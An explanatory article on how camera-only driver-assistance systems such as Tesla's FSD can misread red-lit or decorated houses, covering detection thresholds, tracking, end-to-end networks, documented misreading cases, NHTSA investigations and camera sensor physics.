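# How camera-only driving systems misread unusual scenes such as decorated or red-lit houses

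## What a camera-only driving system does with a street scene

A camera-only driving system, also called a vision-only system, senses the road ahead with cameras, without radar or lidar. Radar finds the distance and speed of objects by bouncing radio waves off them, and lidar finds distance with laser pulses. A camera records only how much light of each colour falls on each point of its sensor. Software has to infer the rest, such as whether a patch of pixels is a person, how far away that person is, and whether a red dot is a stop signal or a porch light. Engineers call this part of the system perception. It can fail by reporting an object that is not there (a phantom detection, or false positive) or by not reporting one that is (a missed detection, or false negative).

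The best-known camera-only cars are Tesla's. In North America, the company stopped fitting radar to the Model 3 and Model Y starting with May 2021 deliveries, and to the Model S and Model X in February 2022, Motor Authority reported. Version 9 of its "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) software, released in 2021, also stopped using radar, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*. The current product, FSD (Supervised), still uses only cameras to detect and respond to the road ahead, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary from an investigation of crashes in poor visibility by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

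Other companies use more than cameras. The robotaxi operator Waymo combines cameras with lidar and radar, and the carmaker Rivian plans a platform with 11 cameras, five radars and a forward-facing laser sensor (Nebot and Berrio Perez, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, 2026).

The example used from here on is a constructed scene. It is night at a residential junction with a traffic light. A house near the corner has red floodlights on its walls, strings of red bulbs along its gutters and inflatable figures on its lawn, some as tall as an adult. Someone in dark clothes is about to cross the road in front of the house. There is no confirmed report of a car misreading such a house.

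### One frame through the classic pipeline

For more than two decades, most developers built driving software as a chain of separate modules. As Nebot and Berrio Perez describe it, a perception module finds and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds. A prediction module forecasts their paths over the next few seconds. A planner then chooses a safe path for the car, and a control module turns that path into steering, throttle and braking.

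Perception starts with an object detector, a trained model that marks objects in an image. For each object, it outputs a box, a class such as "pedestrian" or "traffic light", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. This score is not necessarily the probability that the detection is correct, so detections that score 0.9 may be right more or less often than nine times in ten. Detectors also produce many low-scoring detections, so engineers set a detection threshold and the software discards any that score below it.

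Suppose the detector produces these results for a single frame of the house. The scores are invented for illustration.

| In the scene | Class reported | Score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic light | Traffic light | 0.92 | Kept | Kept |
| Inflatable snowman | Pedestrian | 0.58 | Kept: phantom | Kept: phantom |
| Red bulb on the gutter | Traffic light | 0.41 | Dropped | Kept: phantom |
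| Person in front of the red wall | Pedestrian | 0.34 | Dropped: missed | Kept |

With a threshold of 0.5, the system reports the snowman as a pedestrian and misses the real person. At 0.3, it detects the person but also reports the bulb as a traffic light. At 0.6, it no longer reports the snowman but still misses the person. Separate thresholds for each class would prevent the bulb error, since any traffic-light threshold between 0.41 and 0.92 rejects the bulb and keeps the real light. But no pedestrian threshold can keep the person, who scores 0.34, while rejecting the snowman, which scores 0.58.

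The numbers are made up, but the problem is general. *A Hybrid Approach To Real-Time Multi-Object Tracking* (2023) notes that accepting low scores finds more real objects but also lets in more false ones. According to *ByteTraX* (O'Shea-Wheller, 2026), the scores of true and false detections overlap substantially in all but the most tightly fitted models, so a threshold alone cannot reliably tell them apart.

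The next component, the tracker, links detections of the same object across frames into a track. O'Shea-Wheller describes the usual steps. A motion model predicts where each tracked object should appear in the next frame. The software then compares each new detection with that prediction, often by "intersection over union", which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Finally, a matching algorithm pairs detections with tracks. An unmatched detection can start a new track, and a track that goes unmatched for too long ends.

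Requiring a detection to match across several frames removes many false detections. A track that begins with a false detection usually finds nothing to match in the following frames, according to *Recurrent Autoregressive Networks for Online Multi-Object Tracking* (2017). A reflection that resembles a red light for one frame is therefore usually dropped. Waiting for three matching frames adds little delay. At 36 frames per second, the rate Nebot and Berrio Perez give for version 13 of Tesla's software, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 39 cm between frames, or a little over a metre in three frames.

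A tracker filters out errors that come and go, but a bulb on a decorated house hangs in the same place and looks much the same in every frame. If the detector mistakes it for a traffic light once, it may well do so thirty times in a row, and the tracker would then treat the false traffic light as a steady, well-confirmed object.

Tracking also affects whether the system keeps or drops a real person. *ByteTrack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) points out that most methods discard objects with low scores, which breaks up tracks and leaves out real objects. It adds a second pass in which low-scoring boxes can continue an existing track. In the example, this would help the system follow a pedestrian who walked past a dark hedge, where the detector gave a higher score, before reaching the red wall. It would not help with someone who first appeared against the wall, because there would be no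 track to continue.

*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) notes that a detector typically passes on only a box and a class label, without the context of the scene, and that a misclassified traffic light can then lead to a wrongly planned path. If the detector mistakes a red bulb on a house for a traffic light, the planner receives only "traffic light, red, ahead" and brakes. It doesn't receive the detail that would let a person dismiss the bulb, which is that it hangs from a gutter in a row of forty others.

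### One network from video to steering

Tesla dropped this approach in 2024 with version 12 of FSD, which replaced the hand-written driving code with a single neural network that runs from camera input to control of the car, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, said in the conference talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) that the system turns raw video into driving actions and no longer explicitly detects vehicles or road boundaries. In a second talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), he listed maps, navigation, the car's own motion and sound as further inputs. He roughly estimated that thirty seconds of driving amounts to two billion tokens (small units of data), which the network must compress into two, one for the next steering command and one for the next acceleration.

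One of Elluswamy's arguments for the design is that passing results from perception to planning loses information. For example, a pipeline with a threshold of 0.5 would drop the person at 0.34 in the table above. A single network doesn't need this cut-off, so faint evidence of a person could still make the car slow down slightly.

The same design can also go wrong without detecting any object. Elluswamy warned in the 2026 talk that a network with so many inputs might learn a false cause for braking, such as shaking tree branches. A red-lit house could lead to a similar mistake. If red light at a junction coincided with stopping in nearly all the training data, the network might slow for the glow on the wall, even though no component had labelled anything a traffic light. This is conjecture, since outsiders cannot inspect the network, but it shows why the question of what object the car identified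 may have no answer in an end-to-end system.

The two designs overlap in practice. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls "end-to-end" an overloaded term, and many systems with that label keep a good deal of internal structure. Nebot and Berrio Perez note that NVIDIA runs an end-to-end model beside a classical stack and switches to the classical one when confidence drops. Tesla's network can also output traffic lights, vehicles and road boundaries on request, which its engineers use for debugging. In the 2025 talk, Elluswamy called these outputs "auxiliary" and said that only the control actions matter in the car. Detectors, scores and trackers are therefore still the right terms for most research on misread scenes, but a result about a detector is only indirect evidence of how a Tesla will drive.

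### What the screen shows

Owners usually judge what the car has noticed from its display, which for years drew the surrounding cars, lanes and objects as computer graphics. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of Tesla's owner's manual, cautions that this drawing "may not be a holistic representation" of what the system takes into account. A traffic light that flickers on the screen above somebody's porch is evidence that the software classed something as a traffic light in one of its outputs, but the car may not brake for it. The porch may also have affected the driving even if nothing appeared on the screen.

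The newest software makes the display even harder to use as evidence of what the car has detected. Version 15, which began reaching US cars on 21 November 2026, replaces the drawn objects with Reality View, a generated video of the car and its surroundings from a virtual camera overhead. Tesla says the network that drives the car also produces this video, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026). Tesla's release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), describe the change as replacing "all of the explicit model signals" with one visualization. The video runs about a second behind the road, according to TechRadar's *Tesla drivers hail new 'Reality Mode' update*. Jalopnik's *Tesla Wants You To Watch Its 'Reality View' Instead Of Paying Attention* (2026) reports that some owners are unsure which objects the car has detected. A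 generated image can look right when the driving output is wrong, and vice versa.

The first cars to receive this software were Model Ys with Tesla's current computer, AI4 (also called Hardware 4), and Tesla planned the wide release for December. Older Hardware 3 cars run a cut-down version, v14.3 Lite. Williams reports in *Tesla's FSD Lite Seems To Have A Hard Time Seeing Trees* that the older cars' cameras have 1.2 megapixels and the newer ones have 5. If the field of view is the same, a distant bulb or signal covers about four times as many pixels on the newer camera. A report of a Tesla misreading a scene is therefore hard to interpret unless it gives the hardware and software versions.

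### With and without a driver

FSD (Supervised) is a Level 2 driver-assistance system, which means the car steers, accelerates and brakes while a human watches the road and stays responsible. Tesla had shipped it to 1.3 million vehicles by June 2026, according to Elluswamy. A driverless service, classed as Level 4, operates without that human and only in areas the company has chosen.

Tesla launched its Robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with safety staff on board. By September 2026 it offered driverless rides in Austin and had expanded to Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, while its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still carried a safety monitor, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). Its two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, has carried the public in Austin since September and in Dallas since November,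 according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). Waymo's fleet is much larger, at around 4,000 vehicles, according to Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026).

If a car slows because it misreads a string of bulbs on a house, an attentive driver can press the accelerator. A Cybercab passenger has no accelerator, so the software or remote staff must correct the mistake.

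### Four ways to misread the house

Tesla's most detailed public account of how its cars treat signals covers a simpler feature than FSD that works with cruise control and lane-keeping. Tesla explains in *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a page of the Model X manual, that the feature "uses the vehicle's forward-facing cameras, in addition to GPS data". The GPS data matters because the car also has a map of where some signals are. Tesla adds that even the latest map omits some traffic lights and stop signs, so the feature depends heavily on the cameras. It also warns that the feature may wrongly detect a light and slow the car unexpectedly.

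At the red-lit house, four errors are possible.

- **A phantom traffic light.** The system takes a bulb or floodlight for a red signal. The car slows or stops where nothing requires it, and a driver following closely may run into it. The position of the house probably matters. In the manual's description, the screen shows a light well off to one side as faded and the car ignores it. A house at the end of a T-junction puts its bulbs straight ahead.
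- **A phantom pedestrian.** The system takes an inflatable figure for a person. If the figure stands well back on the lawn, the car might do no more than slow slightly or shift in its lane. If the figure sways at the kerb and the software predicts a step into the road, the car would brake.
- **A missed pedestrian.** The person crossing in front of the house goes unreported, or the report comes late. The car holds its speed, and at 50 km/h each second of delay uses up 14 metres. This is the error most likely to kill someone.
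- **A missed or misread real signal.** The system loses the junction's red light among the other red lights, or assigns it the wrong colour, and the car drives through. The reverse mistake, a green light reported as red, makes the car stop for no reason.

Tesla already concedes all of this in general terms. Its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* lists failures to detect pedestrians and obey traffic controls among those a driver must expect. It also warns that low light can significantly degrade performance, but does not mention decorations.

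One error can also hide another. At the table's threshold of 0.5, the car brakes for the snowman but has no record of the person walking past the snowman. If the car stops in time, people at the kerb will think it noticed the pedestrian.

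## Recorded cases of misread lights, signs and figures

Most of what outsiders know about misread scenes comes from owners who filmed their cars' screens. Carmakers have confirmed a few cases, and NHTSA holds files on many incidents whose causes it has not published. The table sorts the best-known cases by consequence: an error on the screen only, a car that slowed or stopped, or a crash. A separate column rates the quality of the evidence, because some of the most-watched clips are among the worst documented.

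| Grade | In view | Car and date of report | What the car showed or did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | Red "COOP" lettering on flags | Tesla, October 2020 | Red and yellow traffic lights | One owner's video |
| Screen only | Truck carrying switched-off traffic lights | Tesla, June 2021 | A stream of traffic lights | Owner's video, then a second one showing the cause |
| Screen only | Flowers and headstones in cemeteries | Tesla, 2021, 2025 and 2026 | People | Several videos, mostly made to entertain |
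| Screen only | Empty cemetery | Li Auto, March 2023 | Pedestrians and cyclists | Video; the maker accepted the error |
| Screen only | Halloween decorations | Tesla, 2025 | People | One sponsored video |
| Screen only | Small lamp in the road | Xpeng, November 2026 | A pedestrian, with an alert | One driver's post |
| Slowed or stopped | Burger King sign | Tesla, 2020 | Slowed as if for a stop sign | Owner's video; Tesla later fixed it |
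| Slowed or stopped | Stop sign pictured on a billboard | Tesla, April 2021 | Stopped at the same spot on several drives | Owner's video and repeated passes |
| Slowed, by the driver's account | Low yellow moon | Tesla, July 2021 | Yellow traffic light | Video of the screen |
| Unclear | The sun | Tesla, by 2021 | Red traffic light | A passing mention in the press |
| Slowed or stopped | Runner pictured on a billboard | Li Auto, May 2023 | Emergency braking | Press reports |
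| Slowed or stopped | Real ambulance without lights or siren | Tesla, August 2026 | Hard braking at a green light | Second-hand post |
| Crash | Truck pictured on a billboard | Li Auto, May 2024 | Emergency stop; car behind hit it | The maker's admission |
| Crash | Lamp-post shadow, or an "irregular" object | Xpeng, April 2026 | Emergency stop; car behind hit it | The maker confirmed the braking; the trigger is uncertain |

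### Wrong on the screen only

In October 2020 the owner of a Tesla Model 3 posted a video of two vertical flags at a petrol station, with "Coop" in rounded red and orange letters. The car's screen showed the letters as traffic lights. Schrader (2020), in *Tesla Autopilot Confuses Red Text on a Flag for Stop Light*, reported that the lights on the screen flickered red and yellow as the wind moved the flags, and came on when the lettering was easier to read.

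This is the closest recorded match to red bulbs on a house, since small, rounded, reddish shapes beside the road produced a false signal. The evidence is thin, though. Schrader suggests that the driver press the accelerator but describes no braking, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, bases its entry *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Red Letters on Flag for Red Traffic Lights* on a single news report.

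In June 2021 a Model 3 was travelling at more than 80 mph (about 130 km/h) when its screen filled with traffic lights that seemed to fly out of the truck ahead. The owner later posted a second video explaining that the truck was hauling real traffic lights, which were switched off. The car never seemed to brake for them, according to Futurism's *Watch Tesla Autopilot Get Bamboozled by a Truck Hauling Traffic Lights* (2021). The system classified the objects correctly but did not recognise that they were cargo. A detector better at recognising traffic lights would have made the same mistake, perhaps with a higher confidence score.

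The AI Incident Database's *Tesla FSD Misidentified Truck Hauling Traffic Lights as Trail of Traffic Lights* lists two reports of this incident, but one is a tweet sharing the footage and the other is Futurism's article about it. Much of the record is like this, so a case with a dozen headlines may still come from one person's phone video.

Gizmodo's *Apparently Some of You Need a Halloween Reminder* describes a driver's 2021 TikTok video from a cemetery, viewed 23 million times, in which the Tesla's screen showed a person where there was apparently only a vase of flowers by a grave. *Tesla AI Sensor Malfunctions Cause Phantom Pedestrian and Vehicle Detections*, an AI-written summary in the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental body, lists reports of phantom people and vehicles from several drivers, in tunnels as well as graveyards. Another cemetery video, made at night among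 headstones, reached about 11 million views in October 2025. *Tesla Driver Goes Through Cemetery. Uh, What Is That On The Touchscreen?* (Gatollari, 2026) covered another in August 2026.

Cars from Li Auto, a Chinese maker that uses other sensors as well as cameras, have also detected people who were not there. *误把广告牌当真车 高速紧急刹车致后车追尾* (2024), a report in the Fujian newspaper 海峡都市报, describes a March 2023 video in which a Li Auto car parked in an empty cemetery detected pedestrians and cyclists all around it. The company replied that this was "not a supernatural event" and blamed the limits of current sensors, according to The Autopian's *SUV With Emergency Braking Mistakes Billboard Ad For Real Car*.

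The phantom figures that appear on cars' screens in cemeteries are almost certainly a real effect, because the clips come from different owners over five years and involve two makers, one of which accepted the error. A single clip is weak evidence, since a viewer cannot check who was standing outside the frame. Carscoops quotes the automated-driving analyst Sam Abuelsamid, who attributed the effect to cameras having to infer where things are. The clips provide much less evidence about driving. They generally show a car moving slowly along a cemetery lane, with no reported braking when the phantom appears.

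The influencer behind the 2025 cemetery video had made a similar one earlier that season. It was a sponsored video advertising Halloween decorations, which Gizmodo said the Tesla "also allegedly mistook for real people". It is the only recorded case involving household decorations. A paid advertiser had an incentive to keep filming until the screen showed something frightening, and the number of attempts and the car's software version are not recorded. The claim is believable because many Halloween figures are the size and shape of people, but the report contains no indication that the car reacted to them on a road.

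In November 2026 the driver of an Xpeng X9, a Chinese electric van, posted that its assistance system had mistaken a small lamp in the middle of a motorway for a pedestrian and sounded a warning (驾座上的老麦 (2026), *小鹏X9高速误识别小灯为行人 智驾仍需人机共驾*). A short post with a video is weak evidence, but it suggests that a system could mistake a bulb at the decorated house for a person as well as for a traffic light.

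### Cars that slowed or stopped

Tesla released its traffic-light and stop-sign feature in April 2020. Soon afterwards, an owner filmed his car slowing on a 40 mph road because it had mistaken a roadside Burger King sign for a stop sign. The car then carried on, according to Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021). The OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign* (2020) reports that the car also stopped, but it is another AI-written summary, and Business Insider's description of the video is more specific. Tesla fixed the error in a later update. Burger King offered a free Whopper to any owner whose car mistakenly stopped at one of its restaurants.

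The billboard case of April 2021 is better documented. In a tweet reproduced in *Tesla 自動駕駛無故自動煞停讓人怕爆*, a Taiwanese article, Andy Weedman wrote that his Model 3 "kept slamming on the brakes" on a stretch of road with no stop sign. He noticed a billboard with a picture of a stop sign only after several drives and a look at the recorded footage. The car braked at the same place several times, so a passing reflection or a momentary glitch is unlikely to explain it.

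Few owners repeat a drive to check the result. The driver in Williams' report on Tesla's cut-down FSD Lite did so after his car failed to slow for a fallen tree at night in August 2026. He drove at the same spot three more times, and the car failed to slow each time. An owner could test a decorated house more thoroughly by making several passes with the lights on and several with them off, which would show whether the decorations were the cause. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

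In July 2021 Jordan Nelson filmed his Tesla's screen on a highway while a low, unusually yellow moon hung ahead. The screen kept showing a yellow traffic light, and in a tweet quoted in Jalopnik's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Feature Mistakes Moon For Yellow Traffic Light*, Nelson complained that the car "wanted to keep slowing down". SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot System Thinks The Moon Is A Yellow Light* mentions that the speed on the screen does not appear to change. Nelson answered that the car hadn't slowed drastically but that he could feel it hesitate, according to Automology's *Tesla’s Autopilot Thought the Moon was a Yellow Traffic Light*, so the evidence for the slowing is his own account. Business Insider reported that a second owner replied with a video of the same error, and that other owners said their cars had read the sun as a red light.

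Tesla's manual describes the traffic-light feature as a beta that tries to stop at all traffic lights and may also stop at green ones. A car using that feature could therefore slow down for a false light of any colour, including green or yellow bulbs at the decorated house.

All of these false traffic lights and stop signs date from 2020 and 2021, years before the switch to a single network. The flag and Burger King incidents also happened before Tesla began removing radar. These cases show what kinds of thing a camera system can confuse, but not how often the current software does it. The evidence on recent versions consists mainly of cemetery videos and scattered complaints about braking.

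In a complaint that spread in the summer of 2026, a Tesla running FSD v14.3.5 reportedly braked hard at a green light, at more than 80 km/h, and threw the driver's bag and lunch off the passenger seat. After watching the video, the driver concluded that the car had reacted to an ambulance approaching the junction (星辰失控者 (2026), in *特斯拉FSD误判救护车，绿灯急刹车致物品飞脱*). The ambulance was real, but its lights and siren were off. If the account is right, the car recognised the vehicle but misjudged whether it had to give way. The account is uncertain because its source is a brief Chinese social-media post about an unnamed American driver.

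### Crashes

The best-documented misreading that ended in a crash happened on an expressway in Hubei, China, in 2024. A Li Auto L9 Pro braked for a picture of a truck on a roadside billboard, and the vehicle behind ran into the car. Li Auto investigated and confirmed that the system had mistaken the picture for a real truck parked ahead (Wu, 2024, *Smart Driving Error Led to Rear-End Shunt, China's Li Auto Says*). The car was travelling at 77 km/h before it braked, according to Carscoops' *Chinese SUV Duped By Billboard Brakes For Fake Crash, Causes Real Accident*. 海峡都市报 reported that two airbags went off and that the driver had minor injuries to the hands and face.

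The police held the L9's owner fully responsible, despite Li Auto's admission. The owner asked the company for 20,000 yuan (about $2,750), and it offered 4,000.

Li Auto's customer service told reporters that the L9 Pro identifies obstacles with radar as well as cameras, so it was not a camera-only car. Carscoops reports that it also has lidar, but according to The Autopian, only the top version of the L9 does. The radar did not prevent the stop. Li Auto had a similar error earlier, in May 2023, when an L7 made an emergency stop for a billboard picture of the sprinter Su Bingtian.

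The cause of the other crash is less clear. On 18 April 2026 an Xpeng with its driver assistance switched on made an emergency stop in Dali, Yunnan, and the car behind hit it. The owner, who said he was driving at 37 km/h, blamed the shadow of a lamp post. World Journal's *路燈影子誤判成障礙物 智駕突高速煞停追尾 小鵬汽車致歉* reports that Xpeng checked the dashcam video and the car's data, and said an "irregular" object on the right had triggered the automatic emergency braking. The company apologised and promised to improve how its cars handle such scenes. Both sides agree that the car shouldn't have stopped, but Xpeng's description neither confirms nor rules out the shadow as the cause.

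### Braking with no visible cause

Drivers call it phantom braking when a car brakes sharply for no reason they can see. In 2021 Tesla recalled almost 12,000 cars because false alarms could make them brake suddenly during assisted driving, according to Gizmodo. NHTSA opened a separate investigation into phantom braking, PE22002. It sent Tesla a second request for information in July 2024 and extended part of the deadline to October. Internet Info Agency (2026) described a similar case in China involving another make of car, which made an emergency stop on an empty highway in the early hours, in clear weather.

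These events make it hard to tell whether a particular scene caused a car to brake. A car that brakes at random will sometimes do so beside a decorated house, and the driver will naturally blame the house because it is the most striking thing in view. If a reflection of red bulbs in a wet road made the car brake, the driver could just as easily see nothing unusual and report phantom braking. Only the car's own data can settle such a case, and owners seldom have it.

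### NHTSA's investigation of red-light violations

The largest official file on how FSD handles traffic signals is PE25012, which NHTSA opened on 7 October 2025 as a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation. It covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars. The opening document, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), lists 58 incidents, 44 of them from owners' complaints. Fourteen involved a crash or fire. Ten injured a total of 23 people, and nobody died.

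Red lights make up one of the two main groups:

- Eighteen complaints and one media report allege that a car failed to stop fully at a red light, failed to stay stopped, or failed to detect and display the signal's state correctly.
- Six crash reports describe a Tesla that entered a junction against a red light and was then in a collision with other vehicles. Four of these crashes injured someone.

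In the other main group, cars moved into opposing lanes. NHTSA also lists cars that went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a through lane. The counts overlap because some complaints fall under several headings.

At least some of the cars that ran a red light had first come to a complete stop, which a simple failure to see the signal doesn't easily explain. The system may have lost track of the light, read it as green, followed a light meant for another lane, or read it correctly and driven on anyway. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, so NHTSA thought the problem might be repeatable there. Tesla has since taken action at that junction.

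By 3 December 2025 the file had grown to 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The total of 80 is 38% higher than the original 58. Electrek (2026) reported a 60% increase, which doesn't match NHTSA's figures.

For each crash, the letter asks Tesla how the system classified the signals, whether that classification was correct, and whether it conflicted with the map. It also requires a timeline that begins 30 seconds before the first violation. The answers would show whether the software misread a light or read it correctly and disobeyed it, which owners' videos can seldom show.

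Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026, but NHTSA extended the deadline more than once. Its most recent extension, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), dated 20 March, gave Tesla more time for part of its response. There is no sign that the agency has since closed the investigation or moved it to the next stage. In October 2026, UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* still listed the investigation among the regulatory actions against Tesla.

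News reports sometimes confuse PE25012 with NHTSA's separate investigation of FSD crashes in poor visibility, now numbered EA26002. Electrek reported in March 2026 that EA26002 covers nine incidents, including the death of a pedestrian. Neither that count nor the death is part of PE25012. The opening document for PE25012 does not mention decorations or coloured lighting, so the investigation is only indirectly relevant to decorated or red-lit houses. It does show that misread or disobeyed signals are common enough to concern a regulator even at ordinary junctions.

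### Decorated houses and the clips nobody posts

No confirmed case is on record of a car misreading a decorated or red-lit house, at any of the three grades. Apart from the sponsored Halloween video, the closest report is a post on a forum for Tesla owners, in which someone asked whether Christmas lights could fool the car's red-light detection. The poster planned to take control in confusing places anyway, which is sensible but means the driver doesn't find out what the car would have done.

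Viral clips can't show how often these errors happen, because nobody counts the uneventful passes. If the 1.3 million vehicles with FSD each passed ten decorated houses a night for thirty nights, they would make 390 million passes. If one pass in a million produced a visible error and owners posted one error in a hundred, about four clips would appear. The number of clips would be the same if errors were a hundred times more common but owners posted only one in ten thousand. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are unknown.

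Official data do not include the missing count either. In December 2025 NHTSA asked Tesla for the monthly miles its cars had travelled with FSD engaged. Complete figures would allow a rate of violations per mile, but would not show how many of those miles were past decorated houses. In June 2026 Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to the agency which, citing a Reuters investigation, called Tesla's safety statistics for FSD misleading and incomplete and criticised gaps in NHTSA's own data collection.

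The lack of clips is some evidence that current cars don't regularly mistake ordinary Christmas displays for traffic lights. Decorated streets are common every December, so somebody would most likely have filmed the error by now, and the video would probably have found an audience, as those of the moon and the cemeteries did. The argument is weaker for houses under red floodlights, which are much rarer.

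Recorded cases provide almost no evidence about missed pedestrians. When a car detects a person who isn't there, the false figure appears on the screen and is easy to film. When it fails to detect a real person, the screen shows an empty road, and the driver may notice nothing unless the person is close enough to be in danger. The public record therefore heavily overrepresents false alarms, which are less deadly than missed pedestrians.

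## What red light and glare do to a camera image

Every detection starts from the numbers the camera's sensor produces, one for each pixel. Strongly coloured light distorts some of those numbers as the sensor records them, and the camera's processing distorts others as it turns them into a picture.

### From red light to a reading

A camera sensor is a grid of photodiodes, which convert light into electric charge, as *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021) explains. Photodiodes cannot tell colours apart, so manufacturers cover the grid with a mosaic of colour filters. In the common Bayer pattern, half the filters are green, a quarter red and a quarter blue, because the human eye is most sensitive to green, according to *Impact of Power Supply Noise on Image Sensor Performance in Automotive Applications* (2020).

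Wueller, in *Colors challenges in navigating autonomous vehicles*, gives a formula for what one colour channel records:

reading = k × ∫ s(λ) · r(λ) · c(λ) dλ

Here s is the spectrum of the light, r is the share of it that the surface reflects at each wavelength λ, c is the channel's sensitivity, and k is a constant. Daylight contains every visible wavelength, so surfaces of different colours give different readings. A red LED emits nearly all its light in a narrow band around 630 nanometres, so the reading depends almost entirely on how much the surface reflects in that band. White and red jackets both reflect most of this light and look almost the same, while a blue jacket reflects little of it and looks nearly black.

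The green and blue filters block most light at 630 nanometres but let a little through, and the amount varies by sensor. The examples below assume that the green channel picks up 2% as much of this light as the red channel, and the blue channel 0.4%.

### Clipping

A pixel can hold only a limited amount of charge. When light exceeds that limit, the sensor records its maximum value, which engineers call saturation or clipping. A 12-bit sensor records values from 0 to 4095. If a house's red-lit wall would read 6000 in the red channel without this limit, and a pale jacket in front of it would read 4500, the sensor would record both as 4095, and the red channel would show no difference between them.

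| Channel | Wall | Jacket | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, if there were no limit | 6000 | 4500 | 1500 |
| Red, as recorded | 4095 | 4095 | 0 |
| Green | 120 | 90 | 30 |
| Blue | 24 | 18 | 6 |

The red channel received nearly all the light, but it no longer distinguishes the jacket from the wall. The two still differ by 30 counts in the green channel and 6 in the blue. If random noise is about 10 counts per pixel, software can find the edge in green with some difficulty, but the difference in blue is too small to distinguish from noise in any single pixel.

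Halving the exposure would lower the red readings to 3000 and 2250, and the jacket would stand out again. But a camera usually sets its exposure for the whole frame, and a mostly dark street pushes it up. A shorter exposure would also darken the unlit pavement, where someone else may be standing.

The person in the running example is easier to pick out because they wear dark clothes. Fabric that reflects a tenth as much light as the wall would give a reading of 600 against the wall's 4095, so the person would appear as a clear silhouette. Pale or red clothing is harder to pick out in front of a red-lit wall, even though pedestrians are usually advised to wear light colors.

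A red lamp in direct view is far brighter than a wall, and its colour in the image can change as the channels clip one after another. With the leakage assumed above, green clips when the light is 50 times as strong as the red channel can record, and the pixel looks yellow. At 250 times, blue clips too and the pixel looks white. The lens also spreads a weaker glow around the lamp, and this glow stays red.

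*Vehicle Detection at Night Based on Tail-Light Detection* (O'Malley, Glavin and Jones, 2008) reports that tail lights appeared as white spots with a red halo in video from a car. It cites earlier work in which tail lights within 40 metres usually came out white. The paper's detector found the car ahead in 164 of 172 frames of a short test clip. It searched for white regions next to red ones, then for two of similar size at the same height. A string of identical red bulbs along a gutter would contain many such pairs.

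Newer sensors clip much less. Twelve bits cover a brightness ratio of about 4,000 to 1, while *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* puts the requirement for modern car cameras at 120 decibels or more, a ratio of at least a million to 1. Such a sensor could record both the wall and the jacket without clipping, though later processing can still remove the difference between them.

### Turning readings into a picture

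An image signal processor (ISP) converts the raw readings into an ordinary picture. It first fills in the two colours that each pixel's filter blocked, a step called demosaicing. A simple method averages the two or four nearest pixels that have the missing colour. Under narrow-band red light, three pixels in four record almost nothing, so the image of the wall depends on the remaining quarter.

More sophisticated methods may do worse. According to *ILLRAW* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), modern processors often use the green channel to guide the reconstruction of red and blue, because edges normally fall in the same place in all three. On the red-lit wall, the green channel is close to noise.

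White balance then multiplies each channel by a gain so that white objects look white under different lamps. One simple method sets the gains so that the image averages to grey. If the house fills much of the frame and the channel averages are 1200 for red, 300 for green and 150 for blue, this method multiplies red by 0.25 and blue by 2. The wall loses much of its redness, the noise in the blue channel doubles, and a white sign under an ordinary street lamp turns blue. Many cameras limit the gains to the range for daylight and common lamps, so the red cast remains.

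The processor then mixes the channels slightly to convert the sensor's own colours into standard ones. *RAWild* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) puts this mixing at no more than 10 to 20% of the dominant channel. The correction is small in ordinary light, but in the example, leaving white balance aside, subtracting 10% of the clipped red reading from green would remove about 410 counts. The green readings were only 120 and 90, so both would fall below zero. The processor would then set them both to zero, removing the last usable difference between jacket and wall.

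The last step is tone compression, which squeezes the wide range of readings into the 256 levels of an 8-bit picture. This loses detail in shadows and highlights, as *FreqAdapt* (2026) notes. A sensor with a million-to-one range might correctly record the wall at 6000 and the jacket at 4500. But if one standard curve (a gamma of 2.2) compresses that whole range, the wall ends up at about level 25 and the jacket at about 22. Processors can recover some of this contrast by using different curves in different parts of the image. How well that works on a red-lit wall depends on settings that carmakers rarely publish.

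### Filters made for cars

Many car cameras give up some colour accuracy to see better in the dark. An RCCB sensor replaces the two green filters in each block of four with clear ones, which let in all colours. An RYYCy sensor uses one red, two yellow and one cyan filter. *The GYYCy Color Filter Array* (Singh, Singh and Singh, 2026) points out that these filters help with dim objects but make traffic-light colours harder to tell apart.

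Imatest's *Detecting traffic lights with RCCB sensors* (2022) describes an image in which red and yellow signals were indistinguishable because the red channel had saturated. An RCCB camera has no green channel, so it calculates green by subtracting red and blue from clear, and a clipped red value makes the calculated green too high. For example, a red signal with true values of 100 for red, 10 for green and 0 for blue has a clear value of 110. If red clips at 60 during processing and clear does not, the calculated green is 110 − 60 = 50. The signal then appears as a shade of yellow, with 60 parts red to 50 parts green.

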